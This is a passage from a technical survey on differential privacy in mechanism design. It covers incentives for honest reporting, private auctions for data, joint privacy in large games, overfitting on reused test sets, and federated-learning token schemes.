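With four buyers, the choice of price is almost random. With 400, the expected revenue is $383 out of a possible $400. If one of the $3.01 buyers then bids $1, the chance of the lower price rises from 83.6% to 84.3%, which is worth 1.3 cents to her.

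*Privacy and Mechanism Design* (Pai and Roth, 2013) compares the differentially private method with an exactly truthful one, in which no buyer can gain by lying. For n buyers who value a good at up to $1, the private method loses about ln(n)/ε dollars of revenue and the truthful method loses about √n dollars. With a million buyers and ε = 0.1, these losses are $138 and $1,000, ignoring constants. For the same number of buyers, the truthful method has the better guarantee when ε is below about 0.014.

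### Every report is nearly as good as the truth

*Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2010) raises the main objection to relying on differential privacy to deter lying. If no one's report can change the outcome much, people gain little by lying, but they also gain little by telling the truth. Every possible report is nearly optimal, so differential privacy alone gives people no reason to prefer honesty.

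Lying can even be the best strategy. In an example from Nissim and colleagues, every buyer values a good at more than $1, and the seller uses the exponential mechanism to choose between prices of 50 cents and $1. A low bid always makes the lower price more likely, and the buyer loses nothing by making one because she can still buy at either price. If everyone bids low, the seller's revenue falls by half.

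With 1,000 buyers and ε = 0.1, the first buyer to lie gains less than a trillionth of a dollar. If half the buyers are already lying, one more liar gains about 0.6 cents. Each gain is tiny, as the theorem guarantees, but buyers have no opposing incentive to tell the truth.

Leung and Lui (2012), in *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness*, give two reasons why people might be honest even when they could gain by lying: working out a profitable lie takes effort, and lying can feel wrong. The first reason is weak in an auction, because "bid low" is an easy rule to follow. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011) notes that a concern for privacy could outweigh the small benefit of honesty.

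One remedy is to make bids binding, so that the software goes to everyone who bid at least the chosen price and to nobody else. Suppose one of the 100 high bidders in the market of 400 actually values the software at $3.50. Bidding $1 still makes the $1 price slightly more likely, which is now worth 1.7 cents to her. But 16% of the time the price is $3.01, and her low bid prevents her from buying the software for 49 cents less than she values it. This costs her 8 cents on average, so she does better by bidding honestly.

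Nissim and colleagues generalise this idea with a lottery. Most of the time, a DP rule chooses the outcome. Occasionally, a second rule ignores the reports when choosing an outcome but forces everyone to act as if their report were true, which hurts liars. Honesty is the best strategy if

q × L ≥ ε,

where q is the probability of using the second rule and L is the least a liar loses under it on average, with utilities between 0 and 1. (The paper requires 2ε because it uses a cruder bound on the gain from lying.)

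Suppose a city wants to build two hospitals on a 10-kilometre street where a million people live at 11 points, one kilometre apart. It wants to minimise the average distance to the nearer hospital, and proceeds as follows:

1. With probability 97%, it chooses the sites with the exponential mechanism at ε = 0.0003. Residents can use either hospital.
2. With probability 3%, it builds the hospitals at a random pair of neighbouring points and assigns each resident to the one nearer her reported address.

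In the second case, the hospitals have at least a one-in-ten chance of separating a liar's true address from her false one. When they do, the city sends her a kilometre further than necessary, so lying adds an average of at least 100 metres to her trip in this case, or at least 3 metres overall. In the first case, lying shortens her trip by less than 3 metres, because ε × 10 kilometres is 3 metres. Residents therefore do strictly better by being honest, though only very slightly.

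For the city, the noise and the random sites together raise the average distance by at most about 600 metres. This increase shrinks roughly with the square root of the population.

Punishment deters lying only if it outweighs the gain from lying, and the DP rule is needed to keep that gain small enough. Suppose 99 buyers each value a good at slightly more than $1, but all claim to value it at 1 cent. A seller who always charges the price that maximizes revenue under the claimed values charges 1 cent and earns 99 cents. If one buyer admits her true value, the best price becomes $1, because selling to her alone earns more than 99 cents. Honesty then costs her 99 cents, and a rare or mild punishment for lying can't outweigh that.

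The lottery works only if the organiser can enforce the second rule and no single person has much effect on the organiser's goal. It would not work for maximising revenue from the auction of one painting, because a single high bid can determine the revenue. The number of possible outcomes must also be fairly small, which can exclude problems such as matching people in pairs. Leung and Lui warn that the method might not protect privacy, because the actions it forces on people depend on what they reported.

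Leung and Lui also propose checking a few people's reports when the facts are verifiable, such as income or age. If a liar who is caught loses the full range of utility, checking a random 1% of people is enough to deter lying at ε = 0.01. When the goal is to maximize total benefit, *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (2012) adds payments that make the exponential mechanism exactly truthful while preserving DP. Participants benefit only on average, so some may pay more than the outcome is worth to them.

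### Recommendations in large games

Some systems give each person a different answer. A navigation app, for example, collects each driver's destination and suggests a route. Ordinary DP would make the app useless, because the route suggested to a driver could hardly depend on where she wants to go.

Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, therefore introduced joint differential privacy. Alice's recommendation may depend on her report in any way, but the recommendations to everyone else, taken together, must satisfy DP with respect to it. For any two reports t and t′ that Alice could make, and any set B of possible recommendations to the others,

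Pr[others' recommendations ∈ B, given t] ≤ e^ε × Pr[others' recommendations ∈ B, given t′] + δ.

Even if all the other drivers compare their routes, they learn little about her destination.

An app also needs drivers to follow its suggestions. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own action. In a correlated equilibrium, a coordinator draws everyone's recommendations jointly at random, and nobody can gain by ignoring theirs if everyone else follows. The equilibrium is α-approximate if no driver can gain more than α by ignoring the app's suggestion.

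Kearns and colleagues consider large games, in which one person's action barely affects anyone else's payoff. A person can still manipulate such a game, because one report can change which equilibrium the coordinator picks. In their example, people choose between the beach and the mountains, and everyone prefers company. If all go to the same place, those who prefer it get a payoff of 10 and the others get 5. Both "everyone to the beach" and "everyone to the mountains" are equilibria. Suppose a perverse coordinator sends everyone to the place that fewer people prefer. With 501 mountain lovers and 500 beach lovers, everyone goes to the beach. If one mountain lover opts out, or claims to prefer the beach, the coordinator could send everyone to the mountains, which would double her payoff.

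Joint DP prevents this. Alice gains at most about ε by opting out, because that barely changes other people's recommendations, and at most α by ignoring her own recommendation. Using the app and following its advice is therefore within ε + α of her best strategy. The method finds the recommendations by simulating repeated play, in which each player gradually shifts towards actions that would have done well, and adds noise to hide each player's influence on the others.

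With n players, α is about 1/(ε√n), so the sum of ε and α is smallest when both are about n^(−1/4). For a million drivers, that sum is about 6% of the range of utilities, ignoring constants. If commutes take between zero and two hours, this is almost eight minutes, which could well tempt a driver to ignore the app. Halving the sum would take 16 million drivers.

Kearns and colleagues assume that people who use the app report truthfully. Pai and Roth's survey states that the result also covers people who lie, but that is not true of correlated equilibria in general. In a correlated equilibrium, Alice's recommendation can contain information about what others will do. By lying, she might get a more informative recommendation and then choose a different action. In a Nash equilibrium, players act independently, so her recommendation contains no information about the others' random choices.

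*Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) shows how to compute approximate Nash equilibria for congestion games, such as choosing routes through traffic, so that drivers have little to gain by opting out, lying or ignoring the route suggested to them. *Asymptotically Truthful Equilibrium Selection in Large Congestion Games* (2013) had used the same approach. *Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games* (2014) extends it to a much wider class of games, in which each person's payoff depends on their own action and on totals over everyone's actions.

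### Reusing a test set

Competitors in a machine learning contest can exploit test data in a similar way. Suppose a test set has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and the organiser reports the exact score of every submission. A competitor submits 1,000 sets of random answers, flips every answer in the sets that score below 50%, and then takes a majority vote on each question. The combined answers score about 60% on the test set, although the competitor has learned nothing that would help on new questions. Honest researchers can cause the same problem more slowly by repeatedly adjusting a model and keeping the changes that raise its score.

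In 2015, Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman, Moritz Hardt and colleagues showed that DP limits this kind of overfitting. The proof resembles the one about lying. If the organiser replaces one test question with a new one from the same source, DP ensures that the competitor's final model hardly changes. The model therefore does almost as well on new questions as on the test set. Its expected test score can exceed its expected accuracy on new questions by at most 1 − e^(−ε), where ε is the total privacy loss across all the organiser's answers.

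Gaussian noise gives a better limit. If the reported scores together satisfy zCDP with parameter ρ, the expected overfitting is at most √(ρ/2). For example, the organiser might add noise with a standard deviation of five percentage points to each score. One question changes a score by at most 0.01 points, so 2,500 scores give ρ = 0.005, and the expected overfitting is at most five points. If the organiser instead used separate questions for every score, each would need about 100 questions for the same accuracy, and the test set would run out after 100 scores.

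Dwork and colleagues also proposed a way to use less of the privacy budget. The analyst submits a model along with its score on the training data. If the test score is close to the training score, the organiser confirms the training score. The organiser releases a noisy test score only when the two differ noticeably, and these releases account for most of the budget used.

Overfitting to reused test sets may be less serious in practice than in theory. In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied more than 100 Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Most competitors were presumably trying to build good models rather than attack the scoring system.

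### What survives at the ε of a neural network

The limits on what a user can gain by lying are useful only when ε is small. The table shows these limits as a share of the range of utilities.

| ε | One person | Ten people together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 46% |
| 1 | 46% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

VaultGemma uses ε = 2, and at that value the theorem rules out very little. VaultGemma's unit of privacy is also a sequence of text rather than a person, so someone whose website supplied ten sequences counts as ten people.

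The privacy guarantee for Google's new keyboard model covers all the data from one device. The guarantee's full trade-off between true and false positives limits the gain from one device's false data to 26% of the range of possible payoffs. For ten devices acting together, the limit is again over 99.9%. One phone among millions almost certainly has far less influence than the 26% limit allows, but the DP guarantee does not prove this.

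Lowering ε enough to discourage lying is practical for simple decisions. Suppose a seller chooses among 100 prices for a million buyers who each value a good at up to $1. At ε = 0.001, the exponential mechanism loses at most about $9,200 of expected revenue, which is less than 2% if the best price would bring in $500,000.

Training a model with a million parameters (d) on a million people's data (n) is much harder. At the same ε of 0.001, Bassily and colleagues' formula for convex problems, √d/(nε), gives an error of 1, which is as large as the range of the loss. At ε = 1, the error falls to 0.001, but one person could then gain up to 46% of the range of utilities by lying.

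## Paying for data and letting people choose their own privacy

Differential privacy (DP) limits what Alice can gain by lying, but it gives her no reason to share her data. Sharing carries some risk even when ε is small, so she may want something in return. Some researchers therefore treat the loss of privacy as a harm that a buyer can compensate people for, or that people can weigh against the benefits of taking part.

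### Buying an accurate count

*Selling Privacy at Auction* (Ghosh and Roth, 2011) began the formal study of markets for private data. Suppose a hospital knows which of its n patients have some illness, and a researcher wants to know how many do. Patients can't lie about the illness, because the hospital already has their records. But the researcher has to pay each patient enough to cover her loss of privacy, and patients can exaggerate that loss.

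In the simplest model, using a patient's record costs her v × ε, where v differs from person to person. For the same reason that DP limits her gain from lying, a release with a small ε can reduce the expected value of her future by at most a fraction of about ε. If $500 is at stake, ε = 0.01 costs her at most about $5.

Each patient can have a different ε, which is zero for those whose records the researcher doesn't use. Suppose the researcher wants an error below αn/4 at least two thirds of the time. Ghosh and Roth prove that at least (1 − α)n patients must then have an ε of at least 1/(αn):

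1. Suppose instead that more than αn patients have a lower ε. At least half of them have the same true answer, say "healthy".
2. Change αn/2 of these answers to "ill", so that the true count rises by αn/2.
3. By group privacy, this changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^(1/2), or 1.65.
4. The estimate was within αn/4 of the old count at least two thirds of the time, so it still is at least 40% of the time. In those cases it is more than αn/4 away from the new count, which is too many failures.

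A simple method comes close to this limit. The researcher buys data from (1 − α)n patients at ε = 1/(αn), counts those who are ill, adds αn/2 as a guess for everyone else, and adds Laplace noise of scale αn. The error is below about 1.6αn two thirds of the time. For 10,000 patients and an error of 500, the researcher buys from about 9,690 patients at ε = 0.0032. The lower bound for the same error is 8,000 patients at ε = 0.0005.

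The researcher has to buy data from nearly everyone because the patients who ask for the most money may be the ones who are ill. A small random sample does not avoid the cost, because every patient who might have been picked has a positive ε.

To set the payments, the researcher asks all patients for their v, buys from the cheapest ones, and pays each of them what the next-cheapest patient would have needed. A patient's claim then affects whether she sells but not how much she receives, so she can't gain by exaggerating. If v is spread evenly from $0 to $1,000, an error of 500 costs about $3.10 per patient, or $30,000 in total. The sellers' losses add up to half of that. Allowing twice the error reduces the total payment to about $14,000.

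A researcher with a fixed budget B buys data from the largest number of patients, k, who would each accept B/k. Choosing k is harder than in an ordinary purchase because each seller's privacy loss depends on how many others sell. When more patients sell, the researcher has fewer patients' data to guess, so the method adds less noise and every seller loses more privacy. Ghosh and Roth prove that their rules for both cases are the best among truthful rules that pay every seller the same amount.

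*Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals* (Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao, 2014) points out that the incentive to be honest depends on v × ε being a patient's exact loss. It is more realistic to treat v × ε as an upper limit. A patient might know only that she will lose at most $4, and expect to lose about $1. If she reports the $4 limit, she misses a payment of $3.10 she would gladly have accepted, so she does better by claiming a lower v.

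### When the price reveals the diagnosis

If Alice raises her price after seeing an oncologist, the price itself is sensitive. Ghosh and Roth therefore also consider auctions that satisfy DP for both the illness and the price, and compensate people for both. They prove that such an auction can't produce a useful count if v has no upper limit.

A researcher can distinguish a hospital where nobody is ill from one where everyone is only if the patients' ε values add up to at least ln(4/3), or about 0.288. If every patient has a v of at least $1 million, the researcher must therefore always pay at least $288,000. The researcher sees the total payment, so it must be differentially private too. Under pure DP, a payment that is impossible for one set of patients is impossible for every set, so the researcher would have to pay at least $288,000 even to patients who hardly care about privacy. The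 same argument works for any v, however large, which means no finite payment is enough.

A limit on v would avoid this problem, but people above the limit would stay out, and the count would again be biased.

Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao show that the impossibility also holds when δ is positive and nobody outside sees the payments. With hidden payments, a researcher could pay all patients whatever they claim to lose and publish a noisy count, but then everyone would exaggerate their losses. A payment rule that keeps people truthful can't pay more to those who claim to care enormously about privacy, because people who don't care at all would make the same claim. This limited payment can compensate someone who really does care enormously only if the published count hardly depends on her data.

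Some researchers avoid the problem by assuming that the buyer knows how prices are distributed among ill and healthy people, but their auctions can fail if the buyer is wrong. Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao instead assume that some facts are more sensitive than others. For example, a positive HIV result is more sensitive than a negative one. They assume that being positive never lowers a person's price, and that people mind revealing a high price only because of what it suggests about their diagnosis.

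The researcher can then count everyone with a very high price as negative. A positive patient with a high price affects the count exactly as a negative one would, so she loses no privacy and needs no payment. The count is too low by at most the number of such patients, apart from the noise. With a budget of B, the rule is truthful for everyone whose v is at most B/(2εn). Covering the 10,000 patients above at ε = 0.0032, with v up to $1,000, would cost about $64,000, roughly twice as much as the auction that leaves prices unprotected.

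### A private and truthful rule that still rewards lying

People can often lie about the data too. Xiao (2012), in *Is Privacy Compatible with Truthfulness?*, considers a city that wants to build one hospital on a long street, where every resident wants it close to home. If the city chooses the median of the reported addresses, nobody can gain by lying. To make this rule private, the city can divide the street into short stretches, add noise to the number of residents in each, and use the noisy counts to find the median location. Xiao's noise never lowers a count, so it only adds imaginary residents. The result is still the median of a list of addresses, so the rule remains exactly truthful.

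Now suppose the city also publishes the noisy counts so that other agencies can use them. The release still satisfies DP and the hospital's location doesn't change, but residents who care about privacy now have a reason to lie. If almost everyone lives at the western end and Alice lives in the middle, the chance that her report moves the hospital falls exponentially with the number of residents. But her report always affects the published counts, and the loss of privacy harms her by an amount roughly proportional to ε, however many residents there are. If she gives a western address, she protects her privacy and loses practically nothing.

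Xiao assumes that people whose reports don't depend on the truth have no privacy cost, and that everyone else has a cost at least proportional to ε. The first version of the paper, from January 2011, measured this cost by how much information the outcome contains about the truth, given how the person chooses what to report.

Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky (2011) object to this measure in *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design*. In their example, Alice asks Bob whether he wants his sandwich on rye or wholewheat bread, and he is equally likely to prefer either. Under this measure, he reveals one bit of information if he answers honestly and none if he answers at random. But Alice hears "rye" half the time in both cases and can't tell how he chose, so it is odd to say that he loses privacy in only one of them. Xiao's revised version no longer relies on this measure, but still treats a random answer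 as no loss of privacy.

The hospital example doesn't depend on that assumption. Alice may dislike published counts that point to her real address, and giving a false address makes such counts less likely.

### Making honesty worth the loss of privacy

Xiao left open whether any rule could be truthful for people who care about privacy. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* gives several such rules. The paper assumes that an outcome has little effect on Alice's privacy if it would have been about as likely whatever she reported. If the probabilities differ by a factor of at most e^ε, the effect is at most F(e^ε), where F can be any function that approaches zero as ε does. The effect can also be positive, since people may want some facts about themselves to be known.

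One of the rules is for an election with two candidates. It adds Laplace noise to the margin of victory and announces only the winner. Honesty is the best strategy for any voter who values her candidate's victory at 2F(e^ε) or more. To see why, fix the noise and consider what happens if she switches her vote:

- If the winner stays the same, the announcement is the same, so she gains no privacy by lying.
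- If the winner changes, honesty would have elected her candidate, which is worth at least 2F(e^ε) to her. Lying can improve her privacy by at most that much.

Suppose their preferred candidate's victory is worth $10 to each voter, and the effect on their privacy is worth at most $100 × ε. An ε of 0.05 is then low enough to make everyone vote honestly. On average, the number of voters who get their preferred candidate is within 20 of the maximum, however large the electorate.

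The argument works even if one candidate is far ahead. A single vote then has almost no chance of changing the winner, so the winner reveals almost nothing about that vote. The argument would fail if officials also published the noisy vote totals, because a lie could then change the published result without changing the winner. The same problem occurs in Xiao's example.

Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky assume less about how much people lose when they give up privacy. They assume only that this loss, including any loss from revealing v itself, is between zero and v × ε. A voter might then fear a loss of v × ε even when her vote has almost no chance of mattering, so the hope of electing her candidate may not be enough to keep her honest. Their rules therefore reward honesty directly.

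In the main example, a publisher wants to know which of its magazines is most popular. Readers name their favourite and privately receive a free copy of it. The publisher then uses the exponential mechanism to choose a winner, and announces only the winner. If getting the wrong magazine costs a reader at least $2 and v is at most $100, everyone is honest when ε is below 0.02. With three magazines and an ε just below that limit, the announced winner has at most about a 0.5% chance of trailing the real favourite by more than 600 votes, which is a small margin in a poll of 100,000 readers.

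The publisher ignores the votes of readers who report a v above the limit. These readers have no guaranteed reason to be honest, but DP still protects them. Larger polls can use a lower ε and still be accurate, so honesty becomes the best strategy for more people. The lottery for hospital sites can work the same way if the expected penalty for lying outweighs the combined gains from privacy and from influencing the sites.

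### Choosing one's own noise

Hospitals or companies that pool data may not trust anyone else to add the noise. Bassily, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels*, study what happens when each participant decides whether to join and how much noise to add. Each holds one number between 0 and 1 and wants to estimate the average of the population it comes from. Those who join add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to their number, and all members of the group see the average of the noisy numbers. In a group of k members, a member's burden is

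σ²/k + (2/k²) × (sum of 1/ε² over all members) + c × k^γ × ε.

The first two terms are the variance of the shared estimate, from sampling and from noise. The last is the member's burden from losing privacy, where c measures how much she cares about privacy. Someone who stays out can estimate only from her own number, so her burden is σ².

The exponent γ describes how privacy risk changes with the size of the group. It is 0 in ordinary local DP. It can be as low as −1 if secure aggregation hides individual contributions, and as high as 1 if every extra member is another possible source of leaks.

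A member who minimises her own burden chooses

ε = (4/(c × k^(2+γ)))^(1/3).

An organiser who wants to minimise the total burden would choose an ε that is k^(1/3) times the one members choose for themselves, because each member's noise makes the estimate worse for all k members, but she considers only the effect on herself. In both cases, ε is lower when members care more about privacy, and it halves if c is eight times as high.

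For example, let σ² = 0.25, c = 0.0004 for everyone and γ = 0. A member who stays out then has a burden of 0.25. The table compares members who choose their own ε with members who all use the ε that is best for the group.

| Members | ε, own choice | Burden each | ε, best for the group | Burden each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.023 | 4.6 | 0.0053 |
| 10,000 | 0.046 | 0.093 | 1 | 0.0006 |
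| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.0001 |

Suppose all 100 members of the smallest group use ε = 4.6 and one of them lowers hers to 1. Her own burden falls by 0.0013, but the total burden on the other 99 rises by 0.019, about 15 times as much. All 100 members have the same incentive, so they all end up at ε = 1 with more than four times their original burden.

When people choose their own noise, the estimate eventually gets worse as the group grows. Beyond about 50 members, each new member adds to everyone's burden. People still prefer joining to staying out until the group reaches about 195,000 members, when the shared estimate is no better than one person's own number. In a group of a million, everyone would do better alone.

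Bassily and colleagues prove that this inefficiency is general. When members choose their own ε, large groups substantially improve accuracy only if γ is below −1/2, so that the privacy risk falls quickly as the group grows. An organiser who controls both membership and noise can achieve a substantial improvement for any γ below 1/2. For γ of −1/2 or less, the total burden under free choice is about n^(2/3) times the lowest the organiser can achieve, where n is the number of potential members. Ignoring constants, it is 10,000 times higher for a million people. When γ is above 1/2, even the organiser can do little better than if nobody shared anything.

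It is also hard to predict who will join. There may be several stable groups or none, and a stable group can include someone who cares a lot about privacy while leaving out someone who cares less.

If an organiser sets one ε for everyone and people only decide whether to join, nearly all of the inefficiency disappears. The total burden is within a constant factor of the minimum for every γ. For γ below 1/2 and large groups, this factor is at most (c_max/c_min)^(2/3). So if the person who cares most about privacy cares eight times as much as the person who cares least, the total burden is at most four times the minimum.

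The organiser may have to lower ε a little to keep people from leaving. In one of the paper's examples, four people have c = 0.1, a fifth has c = 0.4, and the burden of staying out is 1. The best common ε is 1.71, but the fifth person's burden would then be 1.02, so she would leave. At ε = 1.6 her burden is just under 1, so she stays, and the total burden rises only from 3.05 to 3.06.

The results assume that everyone knows how much the others care about privacy, and that members add only as much noise as they promise. The incentive that led one member to lower her ε to 1 also gives members a reason to secretly add more noise. Bassily and colleagues suggest that cryptographic proofs could prevent this. Their analysis also covers only a single average, whereas training a model requires many.

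### Tokens for clearer updates

In federated learning, a server can reward clients for adding less noise. Some schemes pay money, but organisations that train a model together may care more about the model. *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Pagoti, Sinha and Sural, 2025) proposes a scheme in which clients earn tokens and spend them on updated versions of the shared model.

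They compare their scheme with an earlier one in which a client earns

0.5 + (ε − ε_low)/(2 × (ε_high − ε_low))

tokens per round. The noisiest updates earn half a token and the clearest earn one. Pagoti and colleagues argue that this encourages noisy updates, because it doesn't consider how clients will respond to the rewards.

In the new scheme, each client commits to one ε for the whole of training, and a higher ε earns more tokens. Tokens expire after a fixed number of rounds, and clients can't train on a copy of the model older than that. If a client needs ten tokens to get the updated model and tokens last five rounds, it has to earn at least two per round. If the server gives two tokens for the ε it wants and fewer for a lower one, clients who add too much noise never collect enough for an update. The server doesn't need to know how much any client values its privacy. However, clients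 will drop out if they value the privacy they give up more than a newer model.

Pagoti and colleagues tested the scheme on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photos (CIFAR-10), varying its settings and measuring participation, noise and accuracy. Experiments on standard datasets can't show how much real hospitals or banks would pay for privacy. The scheme's ε applies to a single round, so a client's total ε grows with each round it joins.

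The scheme's main weakness is that a client can claim a high ε, collect the tokens and add more noise than it admits. Pagoti and colleagues consider this unlikely because it would make the shared model worse. But they also assume that one client adding less noise doesn't change the model's value. If so, one client secretly adding more would hardly harm it either, and a client could gain by lying. The server would need some way to check the noise, such as attested hardware on the client.

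### Whether people can put a price on ε

All of these models assume people know how much a given ε would harm them. In Ghosh and Roth's auction, v stands for the value of everything in a person's future that the release might affect, which few people could estimate. Bassily and colleagues cite two studies from 2022 and 2023 as evidence that people can understand and quantify their preferences about DP and weigh privacy against the benefits of sharing data. They also cite surveys in which people report very different levels of concern about privacy.

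Even if people can make such trade-offs, they may not be able to state the exact cost that a truthful auction requires. An upper limit, as in the magazine poll, is easier to give. If an organiser sets a common ε, people only have to decide whether to join, and the organiser needs only a rough estimate of the average c. In the example with 10,000 members, an organiser who overestimates c by a factor of eight would set ε at 0.5 instead of 1. Each member's burden would rise from 0.0006 to 0.001, still about 90 times lower than if members chose their own noise.
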